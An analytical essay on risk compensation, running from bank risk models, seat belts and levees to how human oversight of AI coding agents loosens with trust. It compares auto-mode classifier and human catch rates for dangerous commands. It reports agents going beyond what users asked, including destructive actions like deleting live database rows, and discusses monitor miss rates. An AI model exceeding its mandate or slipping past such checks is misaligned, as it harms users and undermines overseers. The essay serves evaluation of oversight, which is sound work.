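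From January 1998, international rules let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they had to hold against trading losses. Jorion (2007), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, reports that the share of sampled banks and securities firms disclosing value-at-risk figures rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001.

The economist Jón Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, objected that these models treat markets like the weather, as something a forecast does not affect. But traders act on forecasts of risk, and their trades move prices. He stated this as a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

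Suppose a bank limits its value-at-risk to $10 million and owns $500 million of bonds with a value-at-risk of 2%. A shock then makes prices two and a half times as volatile, the rise Daníelsson gives for some assets when Russia defaulted in 1998. The bank's value-at-risk rises to $25 million, and it has to sell $300 million of bonds to get back under its limit. One bank can probably do this without much trouble. If twenty banks own the same bonds and use similar models, they try to sell $6 billion at once, and the usual buyers are selling too. Prices fall further, volatility rises again and the banks have to sell more.

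Daníelsson thought this had made the 1998 crisis worse. He also pointed to the crash of October 1987, when many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling as prices fall. They tried to make the same trades, and the futures market they relied on stopped working properly. He acknowledged that regulation played no direct role in 1987. The danger therefore seems to come from many people acting on the same model, whether or not a regulator requires it.

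His statistical evidence comes from running standard models on prices from the 1990s and dividing how often losses exceeded the 99% figure by how often they should have. A perfect model would score 1, and the scores ranged from 0.35 for oil to 2.25 for Microsoft shares. This is a good reason to distrust the models, but they could have been just as inaccurate if no bank had ever acted on them. The evidence for feedback consists of the two crises and some theory. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) simulated a market with and without risk regulation and found that regulation lowered prices and raised volatility, especially in a crisis. The simulation shows that feedback could occur, but not how strong it was in 1998.

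The finance professor Philippe Jorion argued in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* that the capital rules could not have caused the selling. Most banks held far more capital than the rules required, so a higher requirement did not force them to sell. The requirement also moved slowly, because banks had to use at least a year of data and then average the result over 60 days. Even under the most reactive method, the requirement for a holding of US shares peaked only in late November 1998, when the crisis was over.

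Jorion also doubted that the banks held the same assets. The daily trading results of six large US banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000. In his 2007 paper, he gives 0.17 for the same study and adds that the correlations double over five days.

These are strong objections to blaming the capital rules, and they make Daníelsson's corollary look too sweeping. They are weaker objections to the broader worry about shared models. Hedge funds and investment banks were outside the rules, as Jorion notes, and could set limits that reacted faster. An average over two years can also hide a few weeks in which everyone sold together. Daníelsson cites correlations between US and German shares of 0.09 when both markets were rising and 0.52 when both were falling. Danielsson (2008) later made a more useful distinction, concluding that statistical risk models work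 for frequent small events but not for events that threaten the whole system.

The same distinction matters for AI, because many organisations may respond to one verdict at once. Suppose fifty companies let coding agents submit changes to the same open-source project, and each relies partly on the project's volunteers to catch mistakes. The volunteers will barely notice if one company stops checking its agent's work, but if all fifty stop after reading the same favourable report, the volunteers will receive far more faulty code and have less time to review each submission. An evaluator who studied only one company would miss this effect.

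### Sorting AI measurements

For each result, the evaluator can ask which human decisions affect it, and whether people would decide differently once the system has been declared safe. The table sorts some common measurements this way.

| Measurement | Human decisions in it | Likely to survive wider use? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on fixed tasks with fixed tools and instructions | Few, once testers have written the tasks | Yes, for the same model |
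| Share of recorded harmful actions that an automatic monitor flags | Where staff set the alarm threshold | Mostly, if they leave the threshold alone |
| Share of attacks that succeed | How hard attackers try | Uncertain, since a widely used system is a better target |
| Success rate with the best available tools | How much effort users put into building tools | Uncertain |
| Reviewers' catch rate | How much they read, and how carefully | No |
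| Mix of tasks | What people trust the system to do | No |
| Incidents per user | Amount and kind of use, supervision, and whether people report problems | No |

The number of incidents per user comes from real use, but it combines the effects of almost everything that a safety verdict can change. It can even fall as safety gets worse, if people who have stopped checking the system also stop noticing incidents.

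A measurement in the "no" rows is still useful if the evaluator can break it down by type of task. Suppose a coding agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 of every 10,000 routine edits and 1 of every 500 database changes. At first, people are wary and only 1% of the tasks they give it are database changes, so it makes about 1.2 harmful mistakes per 10,000 tasks. After a favourable verdict, database changes rise to 20% of its tasks, and it makes 4.8 harmful mistakes per 10,000. The average has quadrupled although neither failure rate has changed. A report that gave only the average would now be out of date, but readers could recalculate it for their own mix of work if the report gave the two rates separately.

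Reviewers' catch rate also depends on both how many actions they read and how many of the harmful ones they recognize. If they read 90% of an agent's actions and spot 80% of the harmful ones they read, they catch 72%. If they later read 85%, the catch rate falls to 68% and about a seventh more harmful actions get through, which a company might tolerate. If they read only 30%, the catch rate falls to 24% and 2.7 times as many get through. Whether the original 72% is still a useful estimate therefore depends on how much less reviewers read after the system is declared safe.

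This calculation assumes the 80% is a fixed skill, but it may change when reviewers read less, like the 0.5 in the Phillips curve when policy changes. Reviewers may pick out the riskiest actions and read those carefully, or they may skim those too. An evaluator should measure the 80% again at the lower level of reading before relying on it.

Some comparisons include one result that is stable and another that can change. Anthropic compared its coding agent's auto mode with manual review. The result for auto mode mainly described software, while the result for manual review depended on how carefully people were reading at the time. The comparison is therefore good evidence about replacing the review people actually did, but weaker evidence about replacing careful review.

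Even the results in the first row of the table may change once people trust the agent. Testers usually write clear and complete instructions, but people who have come to trust an agent may write one vague line and leave it to work out the rest, so the failure rate on "the same task" could rise. The developer may also train the next version on records of how people used the last one, so users' habits could affect the model itself. The evaluator can easily check the effect of vaguer instructions by running each task twice, once with a careful user's instructions and once with a hurried user's. If the two failure rates are close, the result can stay in the "yes" row. If the hurried version fails twice as often, the report should give both rates and the kind of user each one describes.

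## Estimating how people respond to protection: roads, helmets, medicine and levees

An evaluator may know that reviewers will read less after a favourable verdict but not whether they will read 85% of an agent's actions or 30%. The longest record of how much less careful people become when they feel protected comes from road safety, where researchers have argued about risk compensation for fifty years.

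Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety research centre, introduced the problem with a simple case. Suppose engineers show that airbags cut the risk of injury by 25% in any given accident. Deaths will fall by 25% only if people go on driving as they did before. The offset measures how much of the expected benefit disappears:

offset = 1 − (harm actually avoided ÷ harm avoided if nobody had changed their behaviour)

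If a device would save 40 lives with unchanged driving but saves only 30, the offset is 25%. At 100% the device saves no lives on net, and above 100% it increases deaths. Researchers can't observe how many lives the device would have saved with unchanged driving, so they have to estimate it. If engineers were too optimistic about the device, the shortfall will look like risk compensation even if drivers did nothing differently.

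### Seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other devices. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had responded by taking more risks. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that deaths inside cars had fallen but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen by as much, an offset of 100%. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

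Peltzman's evidence came from national trends, and much besides car design changed in those years. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several researchers who had found that belts and the new standards substantially reduced deaths in crashes. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used trends over time and found some offset, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* reports that Peltzman accepted some of the criticism of his data. It concludes that belts save lives but that more reckless driving cancels part of the benefit.

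American states began requiring drivers to wear seat belts in different years, which made a better test possible. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data on belt use and deaths per mile driven from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths among people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, pedestrian deaths should rise with belt use.

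The estimates depended heavily on the method. The table shows each one as the effect of a 10% rise in seat belt use, for example from 60% of people to 66%.

| Comparison | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Across all states and years | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Only the changes in belt use that laws produced | −1.3% | −0.4%, indistinguishable from zero |

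In the first row, belts appear to increase deaths, probably because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. Taken alone, that row would suggest a large Peltzman effect. The third row comes closest to isolating the effect of belts, because a new law changes belt use for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the roads are that year.

That last estimate is imprecise, though. At the pessimistic end of its 95% range, a 10% rise in belt use would increase deaths outside cars by about 2%. With roughly 5,000 such deaths a year and 35,000 inside cars, that would be about 100 extra deaths outside cars and 465 lives saved inside them. The data therefore rule out anything like Peltzman's result, but extra deaths outside cars could still offset up to about a fifth of the lives saved inside them.

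Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced these findings in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and added 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Most of their tests found no effect on deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four tests linked a switch to stricter enforcement with more of these deaths.

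In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, the economists Vikram Maheshri and Clifford Winston (2026) think behaviour matters more than this suggests. Crash tests and police accident reports indicate that seat belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find a reduction of about 10%. They blame much of the gap on methods that look only at crashes and so miss any change in how often people crash.

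The criticism of the methods is sound, but the two figures measure different things, as Cohen and Einav acknowledge. Suppose a belt reduces its wearer's risk of death by 45%. If belt use rises from 68% to 90%, deaths should fall by only about 14%, because most people were already wearing belts. Cohen and Einav estimate that the same rise prevents 4% to 8% of traffic deaths. Careless driving is only one possible explanation for the gap between 14% and 4–8%. Another is that the people who obey a new belt law tend to be cautious, so they may have been less likely to crash in the first place.

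For someone evaluating AI, a crash test resembles a benchmark with fixed tasks, which leaves out any change in the tasks people choose.

### Anti-lock brakes and racing cars

Anti-lock brakes rapidly release and reapply to keep the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer during an emergency stop. They performed very well on test tracks, and one forecast was that fitting them to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

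*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an unusually good test of that forecast. Researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without antilock brakes, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied behaviour in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had different kinds of crashes, but their overall crash rates did not differ. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. This suggests that drivers offset nearly 100% of the brakes' safety benefit, although a modest benefit could easily go undetected in the crash record of one city's taxis.

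Evidence from other drivers is mixed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* describes a study of 213 taxi drivers heading to an airport, in which those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. It also cites an insurance comparison that found about 8 claims per 100 vehicles for both 1991 models without the brakes and 1992 models with them.

But Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, found little sign of compensation among ordinary motorists. They measured the speed of passing cars from bridges over four Ohio highways and used licence plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. Cars with the brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that compensation could not explain why some studies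 had found more single-vehicle crashes among cars with the brakes. This conclusion goes further than their data allow, because they measured speed only on divided highways and did not measure following distance.

Their report suggests why taxi drivers and other motorists might differ. In a national survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. In an earlier test-track experiment, drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster only if they had first practised braking hard with them. Taxi drivers, by contrast with most motorists, use their brakes all day and earn more by arriving sooner.

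Racing drivers have even more to gain from taking risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimated that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged, a full offset. In the American stock-car series NASCAR, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found strong evidence that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Econlib quotes a later NASCAR study by Pope and Tollison, which found that mandatory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious driver injuries but increased the number of accidents per race. If those accidents do little harm, the restraints are still a great success, even though an evaluator who counted only accidents would call them a failure. Counting only injuries would miss the change in behaviour.

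### Helmets and HIV-prevention drugs

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, a systematic review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019), found 23 studies that tested whether helmets make cyclists reckless, as opponents of helmet laws have often argued. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and two supported it, both from the same laboratory.

In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely. But careful people are more likely to wear helmets, and their care could hide a small increase in risk-taking. The review counts how many studies found an effect but doesn't estimate its size. Even so, an effect large enough to cancel the benefit of a helmet should have shown up in more of the studies.

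Behaviour clearly does change with pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Traeger and colleagues (2018) combined studies of men who have sex with men and who knew they were taking the drug. With PrEP, the odds of a rectal chlamydia diagnosis were 59% higher and the odds of any sexually transmitted infection were 24% higher, though the second estimate was just compatible with no change. Most of the studies also found an increase in sex without condoms. Some of the extra diagnoses may come from more frequent testing, since people on PrEP see doctors regularly.

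The protection against HIV was much larger than any such response. In the English PROUD trial, McCormack and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 544 participants to receive the drug either immediately or after a year. Three people in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the group that waited. Everyone knew which group they were in, so the result includes the effect of any extra risks they took.

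PrEP protects only against HIV, while condoms also protect against other infections, so people who use condoms less once they start PrEP are more exposed to those infections. Similarly, a seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, who are in more danger if wearing one makes the driver less careful. A company that adds an automatic check for deleted files should also look for harms the check doesn't cover, such as leaked passwords, because reviewers who trust the check may stop looking for those too.

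### Levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river or the sea off low-lying land. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that the United States relied too much on such structures, which could encourage more building on land that would still flood occasionally. Researchers now call this increase in building the levee effect.

Levees are the closest of these precedents to an AI evaluation, because an official verdict changes what people may do. US federal rules require most mortgage lenders to insist on flood insurance for buildings in a "special flood hazard area", where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps these areas. A levee's owner can ask FEMA to accredit the levee. The owner must submit evidence, certified by an engineer, that the levee would hold back a flood with a 1% annual chance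 and leave a margin, normally at least three feet for a river levee. The owner also needs a plan for operating and maintaining the levee.

Once FEMA accredits a levee, it can move the land behind the levee out of the high-risk zone. Owners there no longer have to buy flood insurance, and builders no longer have to meet the federal minimum standards for that zone, such as raising the lowest floor above the expected flood level. FEMA does not test the levee and still advises people to buy insurance.

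The levee must withstand a flood of a size that has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded each year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood that large is 26%, and a badly maintained levee can fail in a smaller one. FEMA's map shows these risks only as a line with high risk on one side.

Many people who live behind levees don't know about the remaining flood risk. Ludy and Kondolf (2012) surveyed residents of a new housing development in Stockton, California, on low land that was behind an accredited levee and not officially a floodplain. Seventy per cent had a university degree, yet residents generally did not understand that they could be flooded.

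A town's growth can cancel out the protection its levee provides. In a hypothetical town, a levee reduces the yearly chance of a flood from 5% to 1%, and each house that floods suffers $200,000 of damage.

| | Houses | Loss in one flood | Average loss a year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1,000 | $200 million | $10 million | – |
| Levee, no growth | 1,000 | $200 million | $2 million | 0% |
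| Levee, moderate growth | 3,000 | $600 million | $6 million | 50% |
| Levee, rapid growth | 6,000 | $1.2 billion | $12 million | 125% |

With 3,000 houses, the levee still reduces the average loss, but the worst day is three times as bad. The town probably won't learn this from experience. The chance of 20 years without a flood is 82% regardless of the number of houses, so the flood record looks equally good in the last three rows of the table.

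Development on flood-prone land can be very fast. In 1993, floods on the upper Mississippi and Missouri rivers damaged or overtopped more than 1,000 levees. Pinter (2005) reported in *Science* that builders had since put up 28,000 new homes in the St Louis region on land that was under water in 1993.

Burby (2006) examined the hurricane protection that Congress authorised for New Orleans after a storm flooded the city in 1965. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which designed the project, expected 79% of its benefits to come from new development that the levees would make possible. When levees and floodwalls failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, water covered about 80% of the city, and more than a thousand people died in Louisiana. Burby argued that the government had made a catastrophe more likely by making dangerous land safer, which he called the "safe development paradox".

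The New Orleans case also shows why the levee effect is difficult to measure. Governments build levees where they expect or want growth, so some of the houses would have been built anyway. Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, found that after a levee was built, urban growth sped up about twice as much on American floodplains as in the surrounding counties. Comparing the two accounts for regional booms, but not for local governments choosing to protect land they had already picked for housing.

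Sacramento's Natomas basin comes closer to isolating the effect of the official classification. The Corps withdrew its support for an earlier certification of the levees there, and in December 2008 FEMA put the basin in a high-risk zone. New buildings then had to stand above the expected flood level, which was impractical in such a deep basin, so construction largely stopped. In 2015, with repairs under way, FEMA changed the zone and construction resumed. The levees did not weaken when the 2008 map took effect, so the classification caused the halt. The case is weaker evidence about the effect of belief, because residents who thought the basin was perfectly safe still could not build.

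AI companies can create the same kind of rule. If a company allows any agent rated "low risk" to change software without approval, the rating will reduce oversight even if the engineers never read the evaluation. An evaluator should therefore find out which permissions depend on the rating, as well as how much people trust it.

### Predicting the size of the response

Estimates of how much riskier behavior offsets the benefit of protection range from no detectable offset to a complete one. Partial or no offset is more common, and the full offsets come mostly from disputed data or from professional drivers.

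| Protection | Evidence | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Car safety rules of the 1960s | Peltzman, from national trends | About 100%, since disputed |
| Car safety rules, later estimate | Crandall and Graham, from national trends | Partial |
| Seat belts | Cohen and Einav; Anderson and colleagues, from state laws | None in most tests |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Random assignment in Munich | Near 100% |
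| Formula One safety, 1963–1973 | Racing records | About 100% |
| NASCAR head-and-neck restraints | Racing records | Small for serious injuries, despite more accidents |
| Cycle helmets | Review of 23 studies | Little or no sign of one |
| PrEP | Randomised trial and review | Small for HIV; other infections may rise |

James Hedlund, a road safety researcher, offered an explanation for this variety in *Risky business* (2000). He argued that people compensate for a protection when they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to behave differently and they are free to do so. If any of these conditions is missing, he expected little or no compensation.

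His factors fit most of the table. Racing drivers know what protects them, and they win by going faster. Many motorists did not know they had anti-lock brakes. A cyclist notices a helmet but may gain little from riding dangerously. A developer can read the new map, buy cheap land behind a levee and build on it.

Hedlund's factors fit these results less impressively than it appears, because each result is easy to explain once it is known. Seat belts are a problem for the theory. The factors suggest that belted drivers would speed up, since they notice the belt, benefit from arriving sooner, and in most cases can drive a little faster. The factors are more useful for ranking situations by how strongly people are likely to respond than for predicting the size of the response as a percentage.

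By that ranking, AI agents belong near the top. Companies publicise favourable results, so users notice them. Reading an agent's work takes time that people would rather use for other things, and a user can often turn off approvals with a single setting. The response should be smaller where users never hear about the evaluation result, or where a bank or hospital requires a second person to approve every change regardless of that result.

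### From real protection to an announcement

Seat belts, helmets and PrEP reduce harm directly. An announcement that an AI system is safe adds no protection, so these studies' reassuring estimates of offsetting behavior don't apply to such an announcement.

The checks in the earlier example catch 80% of harmful actions and let two a month through. A new monitor raises the catch rate to 90%, which halves the number to one. If the company then expands use by 50%, 1.5 get through, so the offset is 50% and people are still safer than they were. If the company instead adds no monitor but publishes a favourable evaluation, and use expands by the same 50%, three harmful actions a month get through. There was no gain to offset, so even a mild response increases the harm.

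An announcement can still do good if people were too cautious before. If engineers are spending hours checking an agent that almost never makes serious mistakes, accurate reassurance frees them to check something riskier. An evaluator should separate the effect of any new safeguards released with a verdict from the effect of the change in what people believe before predicting the verdict's overall effect.

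The road studies also leave out increased use, which may be the largest response to an AI verdict. Cohen and Einav, and Anderson and colleagues, measured deaths per mile, so their results would not show whether belts encouraged people to drive more. The increase could be much larger for AI, because a company can run ten times as many agents but a driver can't travel ten times as far in a day. House-building behind levees is a better guide to exposure than driving speed, although it takes decades, while a software company can expand use overnight by changing a default setting.

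Drivers also have a strong reason to limit their own risk-taking, because a crash could injure them. An engineer who stops checking an agent may save an hour a day while the company's customers bear most of the risk. Engineers will therefore probably relax more than drivers do, unless their employer holds them responsible for the agent's mistakes.

The methods of these studies transfer to AI better than their percentages do. A company could announce a favourable result to some teams a month before others, much as states passed belt laws in different years, or choose at random which teams hear first, as the Munich researchers did with taxis. It could also copy the pedestrian test when it introduces an automatic monitor for security flaws, by planting harmless errors that the monitor ignores, such as a wrong date in a report. Only a person reading the work would catch these errors, so if people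 catch fewer after the announcement, they are reading less carefully.

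## Measuring how oversight of AI agents loosens with trust

Coding agents give more direct evidence about trust than cars or levees do, because the software can log every time a person approves an action, waives approval or interrupts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such logs to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

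Some people were also letting the agent work for longer without interruption. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, before shortening somewhat. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the change came from a small number of ambitious uses. The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that people were also giving existing models more freedom, because better models alone should have caused a jump with each release.

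### Supervising differently or supervising less

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance and rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. An evaluator who counted only approvals would miss these interruptions.

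Some engineers save their attention for the mistakes that would do the most harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four agents at once but checks by hand whatever they write to his colleagues. Another, at the software company Gusto, verifies every step when the agent is working on live infrastructure.

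Interruptions are weak evidence of safety checking, though. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of these interruptions probably kept the work on track and had little to do with danger.

The rate per turn can also mislead, because experienced people may get more work out of each turn. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a novice's instruction typically set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. If those figures applied to the new and experienced users above, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though the rate per turn nearly doubled. The match is rough, since the paper defines expertise by how well someone knows the task rather than by how many sessions they have had. But harm depends on the number of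 actions, so an evaluator should ask for the rate of interruptions per action.

The comparison has other weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to stay, and the more suspicious beginners may have left. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day had they known about it.

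Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other kinds of care. Developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often in 48 of 77 comparisons, and they did not use safeguards more in any of 110 comparisons. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether the more trusting developers interrupted agents more, so Anthropic's explanation could still be partly right.

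Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly more likely to review its actions closely. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. An evaluator who sees engineers studying the code therefore can't assume they are also studying the agent's commands, which can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

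Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities explained only 2%. A catch rate measured on a few conscientious engineers could therefore be badly wrong for other developers, even if those engineers were tested on many tasks.

Warnings may do little to make developers careful again. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more.

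Less supervision can be reasonable if the agent has improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the success rate doesn't measure harm, since an agent can finish a task and still delete something it shouldn't have.

### The case for auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. In this mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, judges proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. Some routine actions, such as reading files, skip the classifier.

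Anthropic argued that the human review being replaced had become a habit. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts is weaker evidence of this than it sounds, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. Better evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they evidently do object when they consider a proposal as a whole.

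Many users had also stopped seeing prompts. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considered practically as broad. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Auto mode could give these users a check where they had none.

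To measure the human oversight that remained, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run even if approved. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands.

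| | Stopped | Let through | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 910 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 116 | 89.0% |

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the decline could also come from differences between testers, if those who got through many prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

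Auto mode stopped 137 of the 143 commands that the testers had stopped, as well as 800 that they had approved. Keeping both checks would have caught the other 6, reducing the misses from 116 to 110. A company that pays people to review prompts at this level of attention therefore gets almost no extra protection from them once auto mode is running.

It is harder to judge how far the 13.6% applies to other people. The testers were not protecting their own work, and an engineer guarding a live customer database would probably read more carefully. But people also tend to take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

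Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model rated the harm, and "seriously harmful" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

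This comparison supports auto mode, but less strongly than the experiment does. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't show how often sessions were flagged. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would turn up in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Anthropic could resolve this second problem by publishing the flagging rates.

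All these data come from Anthropic, which sells the product and chose what to measure and publish. It did hire outside firms for some of the tests. One of them, Apollo Research, supplied synthetic attacks that helped Anthropic reduce the classifier's miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%.

### How much growth the improvement can absorb

Taken at face value, the experiment shows a very large gain. Misses fell from 910 to 116, a factor of about 7.8. This gives a company some room to expand use before people are worse off, because dangerous attempts would have to rise about 7.8-fold for as many to get through as before.

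That margin depends on the classifier's miss rate, which Anthropic had also measured earlier in a different way. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the later figure may reflect a real improvement, but commands chosen to be clearly dangerous may also be easier to recognise than an agent's actual mistakes.

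The next table keeps the testers' miss rate of 86.4% and varies the classifier's.

| Classifier's miss rate | Basis | Rise in dangerous attempts that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | August experiment | 7.8-fold |
| 17% | 52 real cases in March | 5.0-fold |
| 9% | Low end of the March interval | 9.2-fold |
| 30% | High end of the March interval | 2.9-fold |

The quality of the human review that auto mode replaces matters even more. For someone who catches 80% of dangerous commands, the margin is only 1.8-fold with the August figure and 1.2-fold with the March one. Someone who catches 95% is worse off with auto mode alone from the first day. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, writing that the switch is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. In August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

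Fatigue raises the margin only from 7.5-fold to 8.6-fold, because testers were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands before they tired. With fatigue, they missed about 95%.

Estimating how much the number of dangerous attempts will rise is harder. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Nine is more than 7.8, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because an agent that performs the same 90 actions makes the same number of dangerous attempts whether it pauses once or nine times. The margin shrinks only if people delegate more work or more dangerous work.

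Users do seem to delegate more. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, users submitted about 25% more code changes for review. If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, 145 would get through, still far fewer than the original 910.

Overnight work could use up the margin much faster. The Nuro engineer's agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three code changes. He said only auto mode makes this possible. If a user's agents went from one hour of work a day to eight with the same danger per hour, 928 dangerous commands would get through for every 910 that did before. If the longer tasks were also twice as dangerous per hour, four hours a day would have the same effect.

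The catch rate may not stay at 89% either. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Vaguer instructions from trusting users would make agreement harder to determine, so evaluators should measure the catch rate again using instructions from people who have used auto mode for several months.

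An outside test suggests that the result varies a great deal with the conditions. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode, with a substitute model as the classifier, on tasks designed to end badly. Of these tasks, 14.8% had harmful outcomes, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval step.

By 12 November, auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic had announced that it would become the default in most of its other Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. The safety data Anthropic had published in August covered only Claude Code. Programmers can often undo an agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of the code, but users can't undo sending the wrong email.

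### Comparable evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option that sends those requests to a second AI agent.

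In an illustration of use inside OpenAI, 720 of every 10,000 actions reached the sandbox boundary. Each would once have interrupted a person. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Overall, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted, close to auto mode's 89%. But Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of those cases a person would have stopped, so nobody can calculate a margin like the 7.8 above. A company that replaces one check with another should test both on the same cases, as Anthropic did.

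A "sizable minority" of Codex users within OpenAI had loosened their supervision by writing overly broad permission rules, much as Claude Code users had. The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which is another reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof of inattention.

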